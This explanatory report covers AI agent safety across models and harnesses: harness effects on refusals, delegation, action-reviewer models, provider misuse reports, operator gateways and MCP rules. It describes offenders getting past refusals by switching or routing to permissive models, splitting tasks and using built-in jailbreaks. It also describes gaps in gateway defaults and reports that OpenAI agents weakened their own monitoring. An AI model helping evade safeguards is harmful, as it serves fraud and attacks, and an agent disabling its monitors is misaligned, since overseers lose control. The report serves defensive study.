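GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, gave harmful answers to no more than 4% of requests in any harness, but it did not consistently refuse. In the harness that had raised GPT-5.2's rate to 72%, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 8.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% on its own. Most of its answers there were neither clear refusals nor harmful by the judges' standard. If technical errors were all that kept some of them from being harmful, a more capable model might give harmful answers instead.

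The 72% figure probably overstates the practical danger. No chemist checked the answers, and the same harness reduced GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so many of the harmful answers may have been wrong. Lee and colleagues also could not tell which part of a harness caused the change. But the results show that a provider can't assume its model will refuse as reliably inside another company's harness as it did in the provider's own tests.

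### Why the estimates differ

ShellBench's figures of 75.5% and 4.7% come from a standard statistical method called analysis of variance. The method treats the failure rate of model *m* in harness *h* as a sum of four numbers:

failure rate = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

A model's effect is its average minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is calculated the same way. The interaction is the rest of a pairing's difference from the overall average. To find how much of the variation each part explains, the researchers square its values, add them up over all pairings and divide by the total variation.

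The interaction between model and harness can matter more than either one alone. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time in one harness and 30% in another, while model B does the reverse. Each model and each harness averages 20%, so model choice and harness choice each explain 0% of the variation and the interaction explains 100%. An operator who saw only the 0% for harness choice would not know that switching harnesses could triple the failure rate.

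Researchers differ in how they count this remainder. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of models and harnesses on medical tasks, adds the interaction to the harness effect and calls the total the harness share. By that definition, the harness share of safety failures in ShellBench would be 24.5% instead of 4.7%, although part of the 24.5% is chance variation between trials.

The table applies ShellBench's method to the rates the other three studies published, using only models that ran in every harness.

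| Study | Type of danger | Models and harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | Mistakes in everyday tasks | 11 and 5 | 75.5% | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | Dangers within coding tasks | 7 and 5 | 92.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Bai and colleagues | Hidden hostile instructions | 4 and 3 | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Openly harmful requests | 4 and 5 | 19.1% | 50.2% | 30.8% |

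The choice of harness can greatly affect one model's safety even when it explains little of the overall variation, because averaging across models hides the effect. In V³AST-Bench, the harness explains only 1.4% of the variation, but it changed GLM-5.3's attack success rate by 48.6 points. GLM-5.3 alone accounts for about three-quarters of the differences seen when the same model runs in different harnesses.

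The percentages also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. In ShellBench's results for task success, as opposed to safety, model choice explained 95.7% of the variation across 11 models of very different ability, and harness choice explained 0.36%. Among the five best models, the figures were 65.6% and 16.5%. The harnesses were the same in both calculations, but these five models were more alike, so the harness explained a larger share of the variation. Lee and colleagues tested four models from one company, which also limits how much the model can explain. One of their harnesses was an outlier, and without it the harness percentage falls from 50.2% to 26.4%.

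The type of danger probably also matters. In an everyday task, an agent often fails because the model overlooks something, and a different harness may not make it more careful. With an openly harmful request, the result depends on whether the model recognises that it should refuse. A harness that presents every request as part of a scientific project could plausibly change that. None of these experiments tested the same models and harnesses on both types of danger, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement is explained by the type of danger.

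In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety tests, sending questions either directly or through one of three scaffolds (simple harnesses). The choice of test explained 15.1% of the variation in results, compared with 0.5% for the scaffold. Yet one scaffold had opposite effects on two models in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with it, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The scaffold split each question among several workers and usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so some of the change may reflect the altered question format.

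A safety result therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and harness. An operator who changes either one needs to test the agent's safety again, not just its ordinary performance.

### Several models in one agent

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. This makes the weakest-link problem worse, because a provider's model can contribute to harm without answering a harmful request.

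Later work suggests that how agents pass tasks to each other also matters. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 hazardous tasks. Each model first worked alone. The researchers then paired agents, usually running the same model, so that the first received the request and could delegate work to the second.

On its own, DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the tasks. In the pair, the second agent fully carried out its instructions on 77.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% in the pair, because the first agent refused most of the requests outright. GPT-5 fully complied with 22.5% of the tasks alone, but carried out 61.2% when it took instructions from a more permissive model. An operator could therefore change how one model behaves by replacing only the model that delegates to it.

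Two features of the experiment make delegation look more dangerous than it may be. First, the delegating agent was under pressure to finish the task, but the single agent was not. When the researchers removed this pressure, DeepSeek's figure fell from 77.6% to 46.9%. Second, the measure includes every instruction that the second agent carried out in full, even those the first agent had rewritten to remove the harm. Without the pressure, DeepSeek passed on a harmful instruction in 28.6% of tasks, slightly less than the 30.6% in which it complied when working alone.

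Ying and colleagues argue that the rewriting was often incomplete, in which case the true figure would be higher. The increase with the pressure in place is harder to dismiss, because even if the second agent carried out every rewritten instruction, it must also have carried out harmful instructions on at least 53% of tasks.

The researchers also tested a safeguard that an operator could add to any harness: a warning that the system would trace every action back to the delegating agent. With the warning added, the share of tasks that the second agent carried out in full fell from 77.6% to 22.5% for DeepSeek but rose from 36.7% to 53.1% for GPT-5. Like an AGENTS.md file, such a warning may work differently when the model changes.

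### A reviewer outside the model

A safeguard may carry over better if it doesn't rely on the agent's main model to follow it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a small separate model that reviews each action an agent proposes before the harness carries it out. The reviewer sees the user's task, any stored notes about the user, the previous actions and the proposed one. It returns one of three decisions:

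- Execute, if the action is clearly acceptable.
- Ask, if the action could be acceptable but the user's intention or the target is unclear.
- Refuse, if the action is unacceptable whatever the user wants.

The researchers trained the reviewer partly on actions that agents had taken in real office software filled with invented data, including systems for team chat, customer support and health records. These agents ran on GPT-5.5 in a custom harness. The researchers then tested the reviewer on actions from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7, each in that harness and in one built with LangChain. Across the four combinations, its accuracy ranged from 88.4% to 90.5%, and it refused between 89.3% and 92.0% of the actions it should have refused. On an email system that was not in the training data, its accuracy was 85.4%.

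This is the best evidence among these studies that a safeguard can keep working when the model changes, probably because the reviewer judges the proposed action, which looks much the same whichever model proposed it. But the test measured whether the reviewer's decisions were correct, not how much harm it prevented in a working agent. It covered only two main models and office tasks, and did not include attackers who adapted to the reviewer. The reviewer also failed to refuse roughly one in ten of the actions it should have refused, and added 1.57 seconds to steps that otherwise took 3.75 seconds.

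A reviewer that checks an agent's actions cannot stop every kind of misuse. It could block the agent from publishing customers' files, but dangerous chemistry advice can reach the user as text, without any tool call to review. To prevent that kind of harm, the operator would still need to rely on the model's refusals or filter its answers separately.

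## How people misusing AI draw on several providers

AI companies and security firms publish reports on people they have caught misusing models. These reports describe hackers, propagandists and fraudsters who use several providers' models in one operation, or who reach a provider through someone else's account. They also give some idea of what happens after a provider refuses a request or bans a user.

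### Stolen keys, pooled accounts and resellers

A program accesses a provider's models with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the models through that customer's account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including attacks by three sets of hackers who stole keys from its customers. One French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal took keys for several providers' models from a single AI vendor. A thief with a stolen key uses the model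 at the victim's expense, and the activity appears under the victim's name. If the provider suspends the account, the victim loses access too.

Other offenders pool accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used gateway software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. When many people's requests pass through the same accounts, a provider has trouble seeing what any one person is doing. Another China-linked group tried to automate the registration of premium accounts, which would make each ban less disruptive. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure behind these gateways as well as suspicious accounts.

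Resellers offer this kind of access to the public, and their customers can't always tell which model they are getting. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers.

A provider can also switch models without telling its customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought Kimi was answering. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Someone who chooses another provider to avoid Anthropic's rules could still be using Claude without knowing it.

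### Dividing a job between models

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how offenders choose their models. On underground forums, less skilled users debate whether to use commercial models, paid jailbreak services or open-weight models on their own computers, which no provider can monitor. More advanced offenders use commercial models where they can, switch to open or uncensored models when a commercial one restricts its answers, and split the work into smaller requests that look less risky.

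In one case, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker used Claude Code for the intrusions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, then used that analysis to give Claude new tasks. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got around the refusals and kept using Claude. Investigators recovered records from the attacker's servers, including 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out, so they could see both halves of the operation, which neither provider could have seen from its own logs.

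EvilTokens, a fraud service that criminals can buy, chooses which model handles each task for its customers. It uses open-weight Llama models to study stolen emails and write fraudulent ones, and GPT-4o-mini to translate. Check Point Research thinks the developers divided the work this way partly because translation looks harmless in OpenAI's monitoring. The service also has a built-in jailbreak, so its customers don't need to know how to bypass a refusal or even which model they are using.

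A Chinese app studio divided its work in a similar way to run more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Anthropic found that Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Another provider's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had shown in experiments that people can combine safe models to do harm, and the offenders in these cases did much the same.

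### Moving on after a refusal

A refusal doesn't necessarily stop a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, though most attracted almost no attention. It could not confirm the user's claim that colleagues ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own systems. The campaign may have used another model or relied mainly on human staff.

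In another case, the switch was automatic. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. A later version had a pre-release test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude instead of the more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the system's code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

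Some offenders also compare providers' safeguards. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to collect Claude Fable 5's answers to hacking problems for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When Fable 5's safeguards made the answers less useful, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

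A researcher working on bird flu kept using Claude but had to use two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the two weaker models gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In the largest of these studies, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 hackers' Claude accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They summarised what each user had done and matched the summaries to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

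Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Because they selected accounts with detailed records, the percentages may not apply to all banned users.

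Most users wanted help preparing an attack. For example, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. This smaller group had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users. It stood out because its harness connected Claude Code to hacking tools through MCP, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack. If banned, such a group would lose Claude but keep the tools, which it could connect to another provider's model. It might also keep the same harness, since some DeepSeek customers run DeepSeek's models in Claude Code.

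Guru and colleagues did not test how well these attacks would work with another model. Their data covers only Claude, so it also does not show how many of the 832 users had accounts elsewhere or where they went after the ban.

### What a ban achieves

Banning a user may delay them only briefly. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also reports that Alibaba, which it accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale, quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after losing nearly 5,000 in the first.

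Returning after a ban takes some money and effort, because the user needs new accounts and often false identities, payment cards and a way to hide their location. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, which makes returning harder. But one person can still run many accounts. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

When a provider investigates and bans a user, it can use what it learns to recognise that user later, improve its classifiers and warn victims or the authorities. It may also see a propaganda campaign while the organisers are still planning it, before social media companies have any posts to investigate. Once the user leaves, however, the provider can no longer watch the operation develop.

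How much a ban disrupts an operation depends partly on whether the operation still needs the model. The dating apps needed Claude constantly, using it to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. By contrast, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with local models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but not the use of the system. A group developing guided weapons in Yemen had also built simulation software that worked without Claude before Anthropic banned the group.

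### Why many offenders stay with the leading models

Many offenders go to considerable trouble to keep using Claude or ChatGPT despite bans and regional blocks, which suggests that they don't find open-weight models as useful. The operator of the life-science platform already had another model for refused requests, but still returned to Claude after the ban. Check Point Research found that separate criminal groups and state-sponsored spies had settled on Claude Code.

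This suggests that the leading models are better for much of what offenders do. But banned users can also return to the same provider under another name, so they may stay because the other models are much worse, because returning is easy, or both. Stolen keys give offenders another reason to stay with the best model, since they can use it for free.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies that distil Claude need a strong model to copy, so their persistence is little evidence of how hackers or fraudsters would behave. Quality also seems unlikely to explain why the two propaganda campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used ChatGPT. The people running them, probably in China, hid their location to use it, mostly for short social media comments and cartoons. Chinese open-weight models can write short comments too. OpenAI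 could not determine why they chose an American model, but the reason may have been habit or convenience.

The reports may also overstate how often people stay with the same provider. A provider can count the banned users who return and get caught, but it can't track someone who moves to an open-weight model on their own computer. Check Point Research notes that every operation it described was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring. More careful attackers who use stolen keys or their own models may never appear in such reports.

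Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, and it competes with the companies it accuses of distillation. The reports are good evidence that offenders use several providers and return after bans, but they don't establish what proportion of offenders do this.

### Sharing intelligence between providers

Providers can recover some of the missing information from each other. They share details such as web domains, network addresses and patterns of behaviour, privately or in public reports. For example, after OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found and removed an account that was producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya.

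Public reports can help in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company linked a group it had banned the year before to a propaganda operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI presents this as hopping between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) suggests instead that the group was using both companies' tools. The published evidence doesn't show whether the ban caused the group to move.

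Sharing information is most useful when offenders split a job between providers, because each provider may see only requests that look harmless. Anthropic told the other providers involved in the dating apps how the studio was using their models. Each could then investigate its part of an operation it might not have recognised alone.

A warning still has to reach the other provider in time, and its details must match the offender's accounts. New identities and pooled accounts make a match harder, and a stolen key points to an innocent customer. Some services also keep no record of what users send. The life-science platform used one to hide its requests, and its researchers kept using Claude through such services after the ban.

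Sharing warnings also helps only if the other company is willing to act. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts themselves, which makes them unlikely partners. If the offender runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, there may be no provider to warn. One researcher in China, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets and connected the software to a model on an internal network.

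## Control by the companies that run agents

When a user moves part of a job to a second provider's model, the first provider can no longer observe that part. The agent operator usually can, because every model request and tool call passes through its harness.

The operator also chooses the model and holds the passwords and access tokens for the agent's tools. If the operator withholds the credentials for a payment tool, no model can use that tool, even one that never refuses a request.

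These powers matter more when models are easy to replace. An operator with one provider might rely on that provider's refusals and monitoring. If an operator's agent uses five models, each may refuse different things, and only the operator's own rules apply to all five. Using several models also makes it harder for any one provider to pressure the operator. In July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommended using several models to depend less on a single provider, according to Petri's *Microsoft CEO Warns AI Adoption Could Expose Valuable Enterprise Knowledge*.

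Some companies are both provider and operator. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT Agent and runs the harness, so it can apply both sets of controls. A business that builds its own agent on OpenAI's models has to supply the operator's controls itself.

### Treating models as insider risks

In October, Nadella (2026) argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models like employees who have access to important systems. A trusted employee can make a mistake, or an attacker can take over their account, so companies verify employees' identities, limit what they can open and record what they do. Nadella would take the same precautions with closed and open-weight models, without assuming that either kind is malicious.

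Nadella argues that nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or weights the way engineers can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to particular lines of code. He adds that a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever assurances the provider gives. He concludes that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The provider would supply the model, and controls outside the model would determine what it can access and do.

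Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave a readable record that nobody can alter, and he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. He also wants no model to check its own work and no important outcome to depend on a single model. Models can check each other, but he warns that a company may then end up with one opaque model monitoring another. He insists that models' reasoning be readable, though he doesn't think this is enough, because developers can't yet make models report their reasoning faithfully. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

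The comparison with employees is useful for setting permissions, but it has limits. Fear of dismissal or prosecution deters many employees, but a company can't count on deterring a model that way. A company can, however, test a model on thousands of tasks before giving it any access. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells software for building and running agents, and that software becomes more valuable if customers rely on the controls around a model.

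### One tool call through a gateway

A gateway is one way to put controls outside the model. In April, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced free, open-source software for this purpose. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification from the same project, details the checks that its gateway performs. The gateway sits between the harness and the tool servers, so it handles tool calls and their results but not the user's conversation with the model.

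Suppose the travel company's agent has found a hotel room in Copenhagen for €320. The model returns a call to a tool named `pay_booking`, with the amount and the hotel's name, and the harness sends the call to the gateway.

The gateway must identify which agent is calling and for whom. In Microsoft's design, each agent has a session token, a random code that expires after an hour unless the operator sets a different limit. The session record names the agent and can also name the user.

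The gateway then looks for the tool's name on a list of forbidden tools and a list of permitted ones. If the tool is on both lists, the gateway blocks the call. It also searches the call's arguments, in this case the amount and the hotel, for dangerous patterns.

Some tools need a person's approval. If `pay_booking` is on the operator's list of sensitive tools, the gateway passes the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to an approval function, which can ask the traveller. The gateway blocks the call unless the answer is yes. It treats a pending request as a no, and it also blocks the call if the operator never set up an approval function.

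Just before forwarding a call, the gateway checks whether the agent has used up its allowance, which is 100 calls every five minutes by default. Because this check comes after the approval, the traveller could approve a payment that the gateway then blocks.

If the call passes, the gateway forwards it to the tool server, which makes the payment and returns a confirmation. Before the model receives this result, the gateway scans it for passwords and keys, personal information, web addresses that could carry data out, and text that resembles instructions to the model. By default, it blocks a suspicious result, but the operator can have it remove the suspicious part or only log the problem. The scanner treats email addresses as personal information, so under the default setting the gateway might block the hotel's confirmation if it contained one. The payment would already have gone through,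 and the agent might pay again.

For each call, the gateway logs the time, agent, tool, arguments, decision, reason and any approval. It logs the scan of the result separately. The specification doesn't require the log entry to name the model, so an operator that switches models would need to add the model's name to find out later which one made a bad call. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit records what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

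The gateway fails closed, meaning that it denies a call if an error occurs during the check. This prevents an attacker from getting a call through by crashing a check, but a fault in the gateway can also stop legitimate work.

A system that denies calls on error may still allow calls that the operator hasn't approved. In Microsoft's specification, an empty list of permitted tools permits every tool that isn't on the forbidden list. The wider toolkit allows every action if the operator hasn't loaded any rules, and Microsoft warns that its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". To allow only actions that a rule explicitly permits, the operator must turn on a strict mode.

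### An example rule

The travel company might write this rule for its payment tool:

> Block a payment if it is over €500 or the recipient is not on our list of airlines and hotels. Ask the traveller to approve any other payment over €200. Allow the rest.

| Payment the model requests | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| €180 to a listed airline | Forwards the call |
| €320 to a listed hotel | Asks the traveller |
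| €640 to a listed hotel | Blocks the call |
| €50 to an unlisted company | Blocks the call |

The main checks in Microsoft's specification use only tool names, so the company would probably put these limits in the approval function, which receives the arguments.

The rule applies in the same way whichever model requests the payment. If a hostile web page tricks the model into trying to send €50 to a stranger, the gateway blocks the payment because the stranger isn't on the list.

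But the rule doesn't enforce the traveller's €500 budget for the whole trip. Three payments of €180, totalling €540, would go through without a question. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that keeps a running total. PolicyLayer, which makes software for controlling tool calls, gives an example that limits a single charge to $500 and total charges per day to $10,000. It acknowledges that fixed rules can't catch new kinds of attack that nobody has written a rule for.

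### Gateways and refusals compared

A gateway's rules stay the same when an agent switches models, unlike a model's refusals. The gateway can also use information that the model may not have, such as what the user is allowed to do or how many calls the agent has made.

Fixed rules are fast too. According to Microsoft, checking an action against them takes less than 0.1 milliseconds when everything runs in one program, although the full set of checks on a message between agents on a network can take 5 to 50 milliseconds. The reviewing model that Chen, Hu and Wang built was much slower, but it could take the user's request into account.

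A gateway is much worse at judging intent. A search for someone's home address looks the same to a gateway whether the user wants to send flowers or stalk the person. A model that has read the conversation may be able to tell the difference. Protocol labels can mark a tool as one that deletes data, but they don't show why the user wants to delete it.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could read the company's customer list and then post it in a public channel, and the rules would allow both calls. Microsoft is developing rules that cover sequences of actions. For now, it suggests searching outgoing messages for personal data and limiting how many calls an agent can make.

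A gateway that handles only tool calls can't stop a model from causing harm through text alone. If a user asks how to make a poison and the model answers, there is no tool call to block. A gateway between the harness and the model could filter the answer, but the operator would need something like the provider's classifiers to decide which answers are dangerous. Microsoft's toolkit does not cover what agents "think or say", and the company recommends a separate content filter for that.

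An agent may also be able to act without going through the gateway. For example, a coding agent that can run commands on a computer might contact a website directly. To prevent this, the operator also has to restrict the computer's network access.

### Objections to relying on operators

A gateway does not protect against an operator who wants to do harm, because the operator can rewrite the gateway's rules or remove it. The developer of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned was this kind of operator.

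In many other cases, someone other than the operator misuses the agent. An employee might use a company's agent to copy confidential files, or an outsider might hide instructions in a document the agent reads. The operator has good reason to prevent both, since it could lose money or data and may have legal duties. But if the operator itself is malicious, someone else has to restrain it, such as the bank that receives the agent's payment order.

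Small operators, such as someone running an agent on a laptop, have no security team to write rules or respond to alerts. Microsoft says they don't need the whole toolkit, because its basic rule checker takes only a few lines of code to set up. But Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* argues that most teams will find it harder to decide who is responsible for the rules than to install the software. If an operator never writes any rules, Microsoft's toolkit allows everything by default.

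A small operator could instead rely on a gateway that many others use. This saves much of the work, but a fault or break-in at the gateway can affect all of its users at once.

An attack on LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that connects applications to many providers' models, showed how this can happen. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public catalogue from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched victims' computers for secrets such as cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

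The LiteLLM team believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing new versions. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used stolen credentials to publish on PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. Some of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other software, including some agent frameworks and tool servers, installs it automatically.

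Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility and worked with ransomware and extortion groups to profit from the credentials it stole. Google also warns that the attack may have exposed many victims' keys for AI services. A gateway to several providers is an especially attractive target because one theft can yield keys to all of them.

Whether operators were affected depended largely on how they had installed LiteLLM. Its official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and the components it needs, specified exact versions of those components and was unaffected. Operators who stayed on an older version were also unaffected. Others can reduce their risk by specifying the exact version they use, waiting before they update, and giving the gateway keys that expire quickly. Without a gateway, a single break-in might expose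 fewer keys, but operators would not necessarily be safer, because each application would need its own keys and there would be more places to protect.

Agents can also weaken the checks around them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Nadella appeals to a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. An operator can follow it by running the gateway under an account that the agent can't access and sending the logs to a separate system. Microsoft's toolkit works at the application level and does not isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, so the operator has to arrange that separation.

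### How many operators have these controls

Surveys suggest that most companies using agents have only some of these controls. In its 2026 survey of business use of AI, Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Much of the more detailed evidence comes from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming results.

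In a September 2026 survey for the security company Cequence, 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done over the previous 30 days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The survey also shows why companies' own assessments can mislead. While 94% were at least moderately confident that their agents didn't have excessive permissions, only 32.7% said they limited agents' access to what was needed.

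Human approval is more common, at least for risky work. The Paypers reports that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of respondents let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier ones. When an agent went beyond its assigned task, 38% required a person's approval, 24% required a log entry and only 11% blocked the action automatically. Most respondents (82%) had also discovered agents they hadn't known about. An operator can't send an agent's calls through a gateway without knowing the agent exists.

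Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* reports that 21% of 459 organisations could automatically cut off a misbehaving agent's access. Some of the other 79% may still be able to stop an agent by hand. The report also says that 26% restricted agents to authorised tasks and data.

The market research firm IDC (2026) states that 35% of security leaders can't shut down a rogue agent and 60% lack basic controls to contain one. These figures may come from earlier surveys, since Wondrasek, in *The 35% Problem*, attributes the same 35% to a survey by the AI company Writer and the same 60% to a Kiteworks survey of 225 security leaders. Nobody has verified the Writer survey's method.

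American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey that asked 230 US bankers to name the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% named shutdown procedures and another 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline is misleading because a bank can be least prepared in one of these areas and still have some procedure for it.

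*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agent products, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and only four products had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from its model. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. A product may have protections that its developer hasn't described, but a business choosing between products would often have to ask the developer about them.

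## Safety rules written into agent protocols

Many operators lack basic controls over their agents. Safety rules could instead be written into a protocol such as MCP, where they could apply to every harness and tool server that uses the standard, whichever model the operator had chosen. A protocol is a written specification, so its rules have an effect only if developers build them into their software or if one program can detect that another has broken them.

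### What MCP asks of developers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification sets out principles on consent, privacy and tools. Users must understand and agree to every use of their data and every action. The harness must get a user's consent before it shares their data with a tool server or calls any tool. Developers must treat tools with caution because a tool can run whatever code its author wrote. The specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent screens and access controls into their products.

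The consent principles aren't formally requirements, because their "must" is in lower case. The specification follows an internet convention that gives certain words exact meanings when they appear in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that developers can depart from for good reason, and MAY an option. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does use capitals for human oversight, but it says only that there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a tool call. A harness that never asks the user for confirmation can therefore still conform to MCP.

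### Rules that software can check

Suppose the travel company's agent calls `pay_booking` to pay for the hotel in Copenhagen. The tool server can check that the message has the right format and that the access token (a temporary credential) is valid, has not expired and was issued for this server. It can make these checks on every call without judging the traveller or the model.

The tool server can't check whether the traveller agreed to the payment, because a call looks the same whether or not the harness asked them first. If the harness added a field marked "approved", the field would show only that the harness had filled it in. No message can show that the traveller understood the cancellation terms, and whether a purpose is lawful depends on facts outside the exchange.

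| Rule | Can the program at the other end check it? |
|---|---|
| The request states its protocol version | Yes, from the request |
| The token was meant for this tool server | Yes, from the token |
| The client gives its true name | No, because the client writes the name itself |
| A tool labelled "read-only" changes nothing | Not from the label |
| The user understood and agreed | No |
| The purpose is lawful | No |

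Some absolute requirements also can't be checked from outside. For example, tool servers MUST have proper access controls. A client can't inspect these controls, though an auditor or a test laboratory might be able to. Protocol rules work best when the receiver can check them from the message alone and has its own reasons to do so.

### The revision of July 2026

MCP's maintainers released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Developers had mainly wanted tool servers that were more reliable and easier to run at scale (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but several of the changes also affect oversight.

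Previously, a client and a tool server began with a handshake and could then share a session ID. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) now requires every request to carry its own protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, and the server must reject a request without them. A gateway can therefore interpret each request without having seen the earlier ones. In *The New MCP Specification*, Akamai security researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri point out that removing session IDs also stops attackers from stealing one to impersonate a user.

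Harm can develop over several calls, such as when an agent reads a customer list and then posts it publicly. Self-contained requests don't make this easier to spot, because an operator has to link the calls. The revision defines a standard way to attach a shared tracing number to related requests, but using it is optional.

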